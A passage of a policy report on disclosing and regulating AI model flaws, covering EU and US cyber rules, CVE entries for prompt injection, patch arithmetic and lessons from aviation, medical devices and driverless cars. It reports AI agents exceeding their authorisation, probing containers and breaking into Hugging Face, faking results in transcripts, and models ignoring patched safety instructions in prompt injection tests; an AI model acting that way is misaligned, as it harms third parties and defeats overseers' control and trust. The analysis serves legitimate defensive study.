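A maker that breaks the core requirements or the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for giving the authorities misleading information is €5 million or 1%. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, although the later deadlines still apply to them. Open-source stewards, the organisations that support free software intended for commercial use, are exempt from all fines under the act. ENISA's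 *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) states that they must still report to the extent that they take part in developing the product.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies mostly to an agent's software layer. It covers a product and the remote processing the product needs to work, so an agent offered only as an online service may fall outside it. Even then, the act can matter indirectly. Nannini and colleagues list it among the laws that a coding agent can trigger when its code goes into products the act covers. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Whether these procedures can handle a flaw in a model's behaviour is a separate problem.

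### Duties in the United States

The US puts the reporting duty on organisations that suffer an attack, whereas the EU act puts it on the maker of the product. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The proposed rule would cover 316,244 organisations across 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*.

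Nobody has to report incidents under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) yet. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for finishing it. A funding lapse at its parent department then delayed further public meetings until June 2026. CISA also missed its next target of September, reported in Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

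The proposed rule's scope may still change. Many commenters wanted the rule to cover fewer organisations and to match other federal reporting rules more closely. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, use the June meetings to gauge how CISA might respond.

The US government has loosened its rules on how its suppliers write software. A 2021 executive order led the White House budget office to require suppliers to sign a form stating that they followed secure-development practices based on NIST guidance. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew that requirement and let each agency decide what assurance it needs, though an agency may still ask for the form.

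Stricter federal rules will require contractors that hold sensitive government data to report breaches within 72 hours and meet NIST security standards, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* (Starks, 2026). These rules protect the data on a contractor's systems, so a contractor could comply with them and still sell badly written software.

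### How well the system works

Software vulnerabilities are being reported faster than the US government can analyse them. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which takes CVE entries and adds severity scores, affected products and other details. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026). NIST had struggled with a backlog since early 2024, and in April 2026 the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*. That month NIST gave up trying to analyse every entry, and it now concentrates on the most serious ones.

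Flaws that NIST skips keep their CVE identifiers, and the maker may have supplied a score. But many companies use scanners that compare their installed software with the database's list of affected products. If a flaw's entry lacks that list, a scanner can overlook a vulnerable machine.

Attackers have also become faster. Mandiant, Google's security-research business, estimated that the average time between a patch and the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of vulnerabilities in devices at the edge of their networks, such as remote-access gateways, over the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so. The two studies cover different flaws, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a company that takes a month to install an urgent patch is probably too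 late for many of the flaws that attackers want to exploit. Both figures predate the AI systems of 2026.

Those systems have made vulnerabilities much easier to find. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that more than 99% of them were still unpatched. Part of this backlog reflects the delay built into coordinated disclosure. But someone still has to confirm each finding, write a fix and persuade users to install it, and for open-source software that person is often a volunteer.

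AI can speed up repairs too. In the final of a US defence-research competition in August 2025, automated systems found 54 vulnerabilities the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. But a patch written in an hour still has to reach the customer's server, and Verizon's figures suggest that this step takes a lot of the time.

AI probably doesn't explain most of the NIST backlog, which built up before these models existed. It may affect some EU rules more than others. Finding more flaws doesn't by itself lead to more 24-hour reports, since those are triggered when a flaw is exploited. But from December 2027 a maker can't release a product with a known exploitable vulnerability, and easier discovery will make many more vulnerabilities known.

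### Who bears the cost of insecure software

Security economists have long complained that the companies best placed to prevent vulnerabilities don't pay for the damage. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, made the argument in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). A company that ships early can win the market while its customers bear the losses from its mistakes, so spending more on security may be a bad business decision. Software licences make this worse by disclaiming responsibility for most losses. The US government accepted much of the criticism in its 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, which proposed legislation to stop powerful software makers from escaping liability by contract. Congress has not passed such a law.

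Vendors can reasonably reply that their customers cause much of the harm. JFrog, for example, did not decide to give thousands of agents one credential. Making vendors pay for all the harm would also give customers less reason to install patches. But this doesn't excuse the flaws themselves, which customers could not have found by reading the documentation.

The Cyber Resilience Act moves some of the cost back to software makers by requiring years of free updates and exposing them to fines, but it does less for victims. Consumer groups can bring collective actions over breaches of the act, but Hugging Face is a business. A fine on a software maker wouldn't repay what Hugging Face spent cleaning up 41 production machines. To recover that money, it would have to rely on contract or liability law.

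## Which parts of vulnerability management work for model failures?

JFrog and its customers dealt with the Artifactory flaws in six steps: they identified each flaw, reproduced it, scored it, fixed it, verified the fix and distributed the fix. A weakness in a model can go through the same steps, and prompt injection cases often do. But engineers designed the steps for flaws that a given version of a program either has or lacks, whereas a model with a weakness typically fails only some of the time.

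| Step | What carries over | What changes or fails for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Private reports, and CVE identifiers for affected products | Many companies have no policy on reports about a model's behaviour |
| Reproduce | Recording the input, version and settings | The report also needs a success rate, and the old version may no longer exist |
| Score | Questions about access and damage | The standard score has no place for how often an attack works |
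| Fix | Repairs to the surrounding code | Retraining usually makes a failure rarer without ruling it out |
| Verify | Repeating the original attack | A convincing test can take thousands of tries and many wordings |
| Distribute | A new version replaces the old one | Developers can change hosted models overnight but can't recall downloaded ones |

### Which weaknesses get an identifier

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, bar organisations that issue CVE identifiers from refusing one solely because the product uses AI. These organisations should also issue an identifier whether or not a fix exists, so prompt injection can qualify even though nobody knows how to eliminate it. A separate rule generally excludes ways around "inherently imperfect" detection, which probably rules out many jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to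 ignore its own restrictions).

The rules also advise against assigning numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, which includes the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the July attack. The catalogue could list the flaws in JFrog's software but not the model's tendency to cheat and probe.

In practice, companies have given identifiers to prompt injection when it does damage through a particular product:

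| Product and identifier | What an attacker could do | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab, CVE-2024-3303 | Extract the contents of a private issue | GitLab released fixed versions |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak), CVE-2025-32711 | Leak confidential data without any action by the user | Microsoft repaired its hosted service |
| OpsTree REMS, CVE-2026-126767 | Reveal the assistant's hidden instructions | The entry lists no fixed version |
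| Amazon Kiro Web, CVE-2026-136267 | Run commands in a subscriber's hosted development environment | Amazon repaired its hosted service |

Three of these entries are classified under *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of software weakness. None of the repairs in the table is a new version of a model. Customers see a repaired product. A company may also have adjusted its model or instructions, but the public entries give few details about the changes.

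Under this convention, the Kiro entry lists only Kiro Web as affected, although both the product and the models contributed to the flaw. Kiro did not properly sanitize text that the agent repeated back to the user, so crafted text could become a command, but only when the agent ran on certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5 and Qwen3-coder-next. Anyone running the same models in another product would have to work out for themselves whether they had a similar problem.

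By early December 2026, 32 CVE entries cited this type of weakness. At least one, an IBM operating-system flaw unrelated to language models, doesn't belong there. The count also leaves out cases filed under other categories. CWE advises that a different category may fit some indirect prompt injections, in which the instruction arrives in outside material such as a web page. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to classify about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57% concerned AI, and two-thirds of those were ordinary flaws in AI software. Attacks on models accounted for about 0.52% of all entries, or fewer than 700.

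NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends assigning CVE identifiers to software products rather than models. It compares a model to a database. If a website passes an attacker's text to its database as a command, the fault lies with the website, because the database is working as designed. It argues that an identifier for a model would only restate that all models are open to a known kind of attack. NVIDIA makes a possible exception for a model deliberately poisoned during training, because the backdoor is then in one specific file. CVE Board minutes (2025) record a similar view from the programme's AI working group, which found that most issues arise in applications.

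The comparison with a database doesn't extend to repair. A website's programmer can block the attack every time by keeping commands and data apart. A language model doesn't separate the two, as David C pointed out, so the maker of a mail assistant can't remove the weakness and still let the model read mail. An identifier is of little use if it applies to every model equally, as NVIDIA says, but the Kiro flaw depended on which model the agent used, and customers could have acted on that information.

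### What companies agree to hear about

A finder also needs someone to report to. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities, taken from the research firm Gartner's product lists, in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They found 168 policy documents, ranging from full bounty programmes that pay finders to little more than an email address. They searched the documents for AI-related terms and used archived copies to trace how the policies had changed.

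Of the 264 companies, 36% had no channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability, and 82% had no policy that specifically addressed AI. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities may still fix them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has such a policy but has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. The study had no access to the rules of private bounty programmes, and its findings are probably of little use for understanding small firms that add somebody else's model to a niche product.

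The policies that mentioned AI varied in which failures they covered. Ten accepted reports of prompt injection and four excluded them. Three accepted jailbreaks and eight excluded them. Only one accepted hallucinations, where a model presents something false as fact, and six excluded them. No policy excluded unauthorised access to data. A report showing that a hidden instruction exposed another customer's files is therefore much more likely to be accepted than one showing only that the model failed to follow its instructions.

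OpenAI issues CVE identifiers for vulnerabilities in its own products, but its published policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and similar model behaviour (OpenAI, 2025). It asks people to report those through other channels.

### Prompt injection and misbehaviour under EU law

Prompt injection easily fits the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of a vulnerability, a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. In the second version of the accountancy leak, a stranger obtained three messages by exploiting the assistant's susceptibility to hidden text.

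It is harder to decide how broadly to define a single vulnerability. The act will ban products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning those an adversary could effectively use under practical conditions. If a general susceptibility to hidden instructions counted, almost no agent that reads outside text could be sold. A narrower reading would count only a specific route to harm, such as an email that makes a particular assistant send out the contents of its user's inbox. The act ties the requirement to the maker's own risk assessment, which gives regulators some room to adopt the narrower reading.

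Misbehaviour that nobody prompted fits much less well. The OpenAI agent that tried to break out while filling in a spreadsheet had a flaw in the everyday sense, but no attacker was exploiting it. The better reading is that such misbehaviour mostly falls outside the act's rules on vulnerabilities, because the act's narrower terms refer to an "adversary" or a "malicious actor". EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include a harmful event or action without a human attacker, so a lawyer could argue that the agent's own action was the threat, but then the model would be both the weakness and the thing exploiting it. An event that damages a product's security may still be a severe incident.

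### Reproducing and scoring a failure that happens sometimes

Models usually choose each fragment of text partly at random, so the same email may fool an assistant once and fail the next time. A useful report must therefore state how many times the finder tried the attack and how many times it worked. Some companies' rules discourage reports of attacks that work only some of the time. Piao and colleagues quote Meta's rules, which exclude problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced", but an attacker who can send 100 emails doesn't need every one to work.

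A single wrong answer may also not be a flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. People expect it to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use, but a reliable method for getting past the filter is worth reporting. Some failures are so serious that a single instance counts as a flaw. For most others, a report needs enough fairly chosen examples to show that the model does worse than its developer says it should.

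Identifying the model's version is another obstacle. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was. Most of the 12 reporting systems in that study asked only for the model's name. Users of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, often can't see the version. Cattell and colleagues point out that once the developer changes the model, nobody outside can reproduce the problem. Outsiders then can't tell whether the developer removed the weakness or only blocked one wording of the attack.

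The standard severity score, CVSS, partly works for model failures. Amazon gave the Kiro flaw 8.8 out of 10 under version 3.1 and 7.5 under version 4.0. The newer version accounts for whether an attack depends on particular conditions in the target, and Amazon indicated that this one does, presumably because only some models were affected. Neither version measures how often an attack succeeds. An analyst can rate an unreliable attack as more complex, but complexity has only two grades, while the success rate can range from certainty to one in a million.

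The *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System*, a project of the software-security foundation OWASP, would add a score designed for AI. It argues that existing scoring systems don't adequately capture attacks through crafted input, opaque reasoning or gradual changes in a model's behaviour. The objection is that a security team has one queue of repairs, and a separate scale makes it harder to rank an easily tricked agent against a faulty database. A score that included an attack's success rate would also go out of date whenever the developer updated the model.

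Bounty programmes differ on whether to price AI vulnerabilities separately. Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes with public prices for AI vulnerabilities, of which 20 used their ordinary severity levels. Of the 13 with separate prices, nine paid more than they did for most ordinary flaws of similar severity and four paid less. CVSS scores omit the success rate. Publishing it with the test conditions beside a normal CVSS score would give deployers that information without a separate severity scale for AI.

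### Weaknesses without a known fix

Many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025). The paper's example is adversarial images, which are altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Researchers had made little progress after more than a decade of work on the problem. Programmers can often repair ordinary code by changing a few lines, but they can't repair a model this way because no particular line causes it to follow instructions from strangers.

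Companies give the same reason for refusing reports. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Google's statement that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be infeasible. They describe these as products that their makers acknowledge they can never fix, "or at least not directly".

Sinha and colleagues point to similar problems in ordinary computing, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the protocol that routes internet traffic between networks, which is insecure by design and too widely used to replace. Engineers patch the specific attacks they know about, make new ones harder to carry out and put other defences around the weak part. Sinha and colleagues suggest doing the same with AI by treating prompt injection as a class of weakness and each working attack on a product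 as a separate vulnerability. The CVE entries for GitLab and Kiro already follow this pattern.

Training can also make a difference even when a failure has "no known fix". *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark that hid malicious instructions in files an agent reads. The attacks succeeded 7–17% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 57–83% against Google's Gemini models. Choosing the better model would prevent most of the successful attacks, but an attacker could still get through by trying again.

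### When is a partial fix good enough?

Suppose each try at an attack on the accountants' assistant has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that 500 tries all fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.3%.

The developer then retrains the model and makes the attack ten times less likely to work. The chance of at least one success in 500 tries is still 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39.4%. The attacker can get back to 99.3% by sending 5,000 emails. To keep the risk over 500 tries below 1%, the developer would need to cut the attack's success rate to about one in 50,000, which is 500 times lower than before the retraining.

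Independence means that every try has the same chance of success, whatever happened on the others. Real attacks depart from this in both directions:

- Attackers learn. If one wording nearly works, the next will be closer, so the chance rises with each try.
- The average can hide a split. Perhaps one wording in 100 works every time and the other 99 never do. An attacker who finds the good one no longer needs luck, and can use it on every customer with the same model and setup.
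- The split may instead lie between customers. If one firm in 100 has a setup that always fails and the rest are immune, then 500 tries against a randomly chosen firm have only a 1% chance of success.
- Defenders may notice. A mail system that blocks a sender after 20 suspicious messages prevents the other 480 tries.

The calculation therefore illustrates how repetition works but is a poor forecast for any one firm. It also shows why the usual way of verifying a patch is too weak. If engineers repeat the original one-in-100 attack 100 times against an unchanged model, there is about a 37% chance that every attempt fails and the model looks repaired. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row, and even then the result would apply only to the wordings they tested.

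A developer who calls such a weakness fixed should say how often attacks still succeed, which attacks that rate covers and how many tries it allows. A deployer can then decide whether the rate is tolerable for its use. One success in 1,000 may be acceptable for an assistant that suggests restaurants, but not for one that reads thousands of strangers' emails a week and can forward a law firm's correspondence. The CVE rules can accommodate such partial fixes, because the issuing organisation may treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability or keep the old identifier.

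### Patches written in plain language

Mecca and colleagues tested patches that work only if a model follows them. They studied skills, which are packages of written instructions, scripts and settings that people download to teach an agent a task. Their scanner, SkillSecurer, uses a language model to find risky passages in a skill and propose corrections. It flagged 168 of 954 popular skills (17.6%) and produced 289 findings.

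Three reviewers independently examined 100 of the findings, and at least two of them confirmed 84. Most of the rejected findings depended on an attacker controlling something that nothing in the skill suggested they could control. The reviewers attributed the confirmed problems to careless design and saw no sign of deliberate attacks. They were able to assess 75 patches and judged 65 effective.

The researchers then attacked five of the flagged skills, running each with six models. The attack worked in 13 of the 30 runs. With the patches in place it worked in three.

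In one of those three, the patch told the agent to show a warning and wait for the user's agreement. DeepSeek V4 Flash skipped the warning and ran the script. Mecca and colleagues consider the patch correct and say the model ignored it. In the other two, the patch banned sharing a login code, but the ban was in the skill's troubleshooting section, which the models never reached. Some models described an attack as suspicious but carried it out anyway.

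The fall from 13 to three is encouraging, but it isn't a general success rate. The researchers picked the five skills to cover different kinds of flaw, and each model ran each skill only once in each condition. As the arithmetic above shows, one clean run is only weak evidence about an attack that works occasionally.

Coordinated disclosure worked normally here. Each skill had an author, so the researchers could notify all the authors, offer help and withhold the skills' names in the meantime.

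### Shared models and hosted models

Because most prominent agents rely on a few model families, a weakness in one model can affect many companies. A company that receives a report of the weakness may be unable to retrain the model, and whoever found it may not know which model the company's product uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either forward such reports to the model's developer or say publicly whose model they use.

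Under the CVE rules, a flaw in shared code gets one identifier, however many products contain the code. When products are vulnerable because they rely on another product, each gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use that product, and they all share one if there isn't. Giving GitLab and Kiro separate entries in effect assumes that companies can use a language model securely. That is plausible for an agent with few powers, but much less so for one that must read strangers' messages and act on them.

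Some attacks work on models from different developers even when the models share no code. Longpre and colleagues note that organisations that receive a report don't pass it on by default, so whoever finds such an attack has to report it to each affected developer.

Fixes can be distributed faster for a hosted model than for ordinary software, because the developer can replace every copy in one afternoon without waiting for customers to install anything. According to Amazon's entry for Kiro, customers need take no action. The drawback is that the deployer's agent can also change overnight. A model that has become more cautious about hidden instructions may refuse legitimate work that it handled properly the day before.

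There may also be no public record of the change. OpenAI generally doesn't issue identifiers for flaws on its own servers. Amazon issued one for a flaw in Kiro and listed the affected dates, 18 May to 30 October, instead of version numbers. A customer can use those dates to check whether the flaw could have been involved in an incident in July, for example. Other hosted services could easily do the same.

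After people download a model, its developer can publish a better version, but anyone with the old one can keep using it, and an attacker can study a private copy indefinitely.

### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Cattell and colleagues proposed a parallel system called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. It would cover any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits, including bias and other problems that are not security vulnerabilities. Developers would publish the purpose and limits in advance, software would check reports where possible, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

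The developer writes the standard it has to meet, which is an obvious weakness. The proposal tries to address this by extending the scope to common uses the developer didn't foresee. Evidence is a harder problem, because a company can reject a valid report by saying that its overall error rate is within limits, and outsiders can't check this without the company's data. A finder can also pick out a few very bad answers from a model that performs well. A panel could settle such cases only if the developer let it test the model.

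Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and built FLARE-AI, a system that makes reporting simpler. The forms they surveyed had between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. FLARE-AI users first answer a few questions, then see only the relevant fields, and can send one report to several developers and databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that a coordination centre could let organisations subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would automatically receive reports about its Llama 3.3 model.

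Sharing reports more widely is risky when there is no fix. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, secrecy can end once there is a patch. But an attack that works on many models may never have a complete fix, so each extra recipient could leak it and there may be no safe date for publication. Sinha and colleagues expect such cases to need longer timelines and more coordination. Deployers still need enough information to limit the damage, so a centre could tell them which tools and permissions are at risk without sharing the text of the working attack.

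Some also argue that AI needs a separate system because cybersecurity's rules were made for a different kind of problem and could hold the field back. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether it runs through code or a model. EchoLeak supports their view, since with separate systems the finder would have had to decide which half of the flaw to report to which.

Outside researchers need protection as well as a reporting form. Testing a model's limits usually breaks its terms of use, so a company could close the researcher's account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue over work done for research. Piao and colleagues found some form of legal protection in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't.

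A company's promise not to sue researchers covers only its own civil claims, so a prosecutor can still bring charges. This matters most for image models, where a tester may produce material that is illegal to create or possess for any reason. Only one of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI study gave guidance on child sexual abuse material. Companies also worry that attackers will pose as researchers. Companies can address this better by setting conditions on conduct, such as using only test accounts and reporting promptly, than by protecting only approved institutions, since independent researchers find flaws too.

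### Containing the model instead

Deployers can limit the harm a model does when it follows hostile text, even if developers can't make it ignore such text reliably. Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts by putting the right controls around them. In the third version of the accountancy leak, switching off the send permission makes that particular leak impossible, however many emails the attacker sends. No plausible amount of retraining would achieve that. The fix also still works if the model is replaced, and it works regardless of why the model misbehaved.

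The control has to sit in code that the model can't skip. A model can ignore an instruction to ask for approval, as the DeepSeek run showed, whereas a mail server that refuses to send without a click from the user enforces the rule. The control should also check the details of each action, because injected text can change the values an agent passes to a tool as well as its choice of tool, as *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) notes. Without that check, an assistant with permission to send mail could send it to the wrong address.

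Containment is weakest when the dangerous action is part of the job. Mecca and colleagues ran their attacks in a container that exposed only the tools and permissions each skill needed, and 13 of the 30 still worked. One skill had to run code from other people's contributions to a project, so an attacker contributed malicious code. The accountants have the same problem with the stranger's email. They could restrict the assistant to the current conversation or have someone approve each reply, but either change would lose some of the convenience they bought it for.

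A capable agent may also look for gaps in the container, as OpenAI's agents did when they rebuilt their message board using only their permission to install packages.

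## How do other safety-critical sectors regulate failures that cannot simply be patched?

Retraining can make a model failure rarer, and containment can limit the damage, but neither removes the failure. Regulators of aircraft, medical devices, driverless cars and automated trading already deal with similar failures. Pilots will always make some mistakes, and medical software that learns will change after approval. A driverless car can misjudge a road layout its makers never tested, and a trading program can lose hundreds of millions of dollars before its owner finds the fault.

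### Aviation: near misses, investigations and repair orders

In US aviation, one body collects confessions, another investigates accidents and a third orders repairs.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so a pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway has a good reason to keep quiet. The space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected reports of such incidents since the 1970s through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure. NASA stamps the strip of the form that bears the reporter's name and contact details, returns it as proof of filing and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask who they were, and under its rules it may not use the report to punish anyone. These protections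 do not cover reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

A report doesn't erase the violation. If the FAA learns of it from another source, it can still make a finding against the pilot, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
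- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

The stamped strip is therefore worth having, and pilots have an incentive to report quickly.

NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* puts the total number of reports at more than 2 million. According to NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, the programme's director, Linda Connell, credited these reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical stages of a flight. The FAA wrote in 2021 that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality. This is good evidence that people trust the system and that regulators learn from it, but much weaker evidence about how many accidents it has prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period.

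The US railway regulator copied the FAA's voluntary reporting programme, also with NASA in charge, and mostly failed. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. They doubt AI companies would be more willing to join, because developers compete closely and are reluctant to share technical details. The industry also has almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

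ASRS also protects people from a regulator that can take away their licence. An engineer at an AI company has no licence to lose and may be more afraid of the employer, and a regulator's promise not to punish would not address that fear. ASRS's condition that a violation be inadvertent would also need rewriting. OpenAI did not intend the break-in at Hugging Face, but its agents wrote that they were exceeding their authorisation.

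The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but can't fine anyone or change a rule. It determines the probable cause and makes recommendations, which the FAA must answer but may reject. The manufacturer and the airline usually help investigate because they know the aircraft best, but the board controls the conclusions. US law bars the use of the board's findings on cause in lawsuits for damages. Wei and Heim believe the lack of regulatory power makes companies more willing to take part, because they gain access to information without handing it to the body that might penalise them.

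METR's investigation of the July break-in had some of these features, but OpenAI chose the period it covered and could redact material. The NTSB can demand records and take custody of wreckage. It also benefits from flight recorders, which airliners must carry and manufacturers build to a common standard. The company running an agent decides what form its logs take, and in July some of the agents' transcripts contained faked results. An independent investigator of agents would need both a recorder the agent can't alter and the legal power to read it.

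When the FAA finds a defect that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive. This is a binding order to inspect, repair or change the operation of every affected aircraft, usually by a deadline. An owner who ignores it can't legally fly the aircraft.

Such an order is only as good as the diagnosis behind it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual but left the flight-control software unchanged. This was a partial fix, much like telling an AI agent to ask for approval. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The FAA then grounded the fleet, which allowed time to find a better fix, and in November 2020 it issued a directive that required new software, among other changes, before the aircraft could fly passengers again.

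Airworthiness directives work because every aircraft has a registration, and aircraft of one type share parts that an inspector can find. Nobody keeps a register of deployed agents, and two agents built on the same model may have different tools and permissions. CISA's patching deadlines for federal agencies are the nearest equivalent in computing.

### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

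The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale and then collects reports of problems. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused, or five working days if it must act urgently to prevent substantial harm. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody but would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Manufacturers must therefore report some near misses, whereas pilots' reports to NASA are voluntary. Hospitals have their own reporting duties, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

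In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues credit the FDA's reporting systems with helping to identify unsafe products and prompt recalls. They also warn that systems relying on voluntary reports miss many events, even when the law protects the people who report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database are ones manufacturers must submit by law, so the agency would probably receive far fewer without that requirement.

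A manufacturer can recall a medical device either by taking it back or by correcting it where it is, sometimes with a software update. Most recalls are voluntary, although the FDA can order one if a device is likely to cause serious harm.

Retrained software poses a different problem, because the version the FDA reviewed may soon be out of date. A manufacturer normally needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their risks and benefits. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another application.

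For example, the plan for a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain the program on images from a new type of scanner. The new version could replace the old one only if, on scans kept out of training, it found at least as many strokes and raised no more false alarms. Teaching the program to find tumours would need a fresh review, because the plan does not cover new purposes.

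The scheme is too new to have produced much evidence about patient safety. It is attractive for regulating agents mainly because it addresses hosted models that can change overnight. A developer with such a plan would have to state in advance what may change and which test result would block the release.

The comparison is weakest for general-purpose agents. A stroke detector has one stated purpose, and doctors can check its answers. Nobody can list everything a general agent may do, and some of the changes that matter are side effects of training. OpenAI did not intend its research model to build message boards, and a test would have caught this only if somebody had thought to look for it. A plan is much more realistic for a narrow product such as the accountants' email assistant. The software company could run the same set of hidden-instruction attacks before every change of model and keep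 the old model if the new one did worse.

### Driverless cars: crash reports and recalls by software update

A driverless car is probably the closest existing analogue to an AI agent. It pursues a goal over many steps, its behaviour depends partly on trained models, and its maker can replace the software remotely.

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving vehicles with automated systems. The current order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A company must report a driverless car's crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag inflates or a vehicle needs towing. Reports on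 many less serious crashes are due by the middle of the following month.

The order makes it hard for a company to delay reporting by claiming uncertainty. The reporting deadline runs from when the company hears of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. A car also counts as involved if it contributed to a crash without touching anything. Penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

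NHTSA used to give companies one day to report the most serious crashes. Its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that this deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. Most companies contacted the agency directly about the worst crashes anyway. NHTSA kept monthly reports for less serious crashes, partly because remote updates can quickly change how a car behaves. A very short deadline is justified only if the agency is ready to act on the report.

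NHTSA calls these reports a primary source of information about possible defects, though it wrote this while seeking permission to keep collecting them. The reports depend on the company's honesty. In October 2023, a driverless car run by General Motors' Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

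A rule triggered by crashes also misses dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had a series of such incidents in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six in April, in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The driving system had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A similar error in an agent would look much more like a model failure than a software failure.

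Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. It began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June and finished updating all 3,871 cars by 29 June. The update took only two weeks because Waymo owns its whole fleet, whereas an ordinary recall can take years because owners have to bring their cars in.

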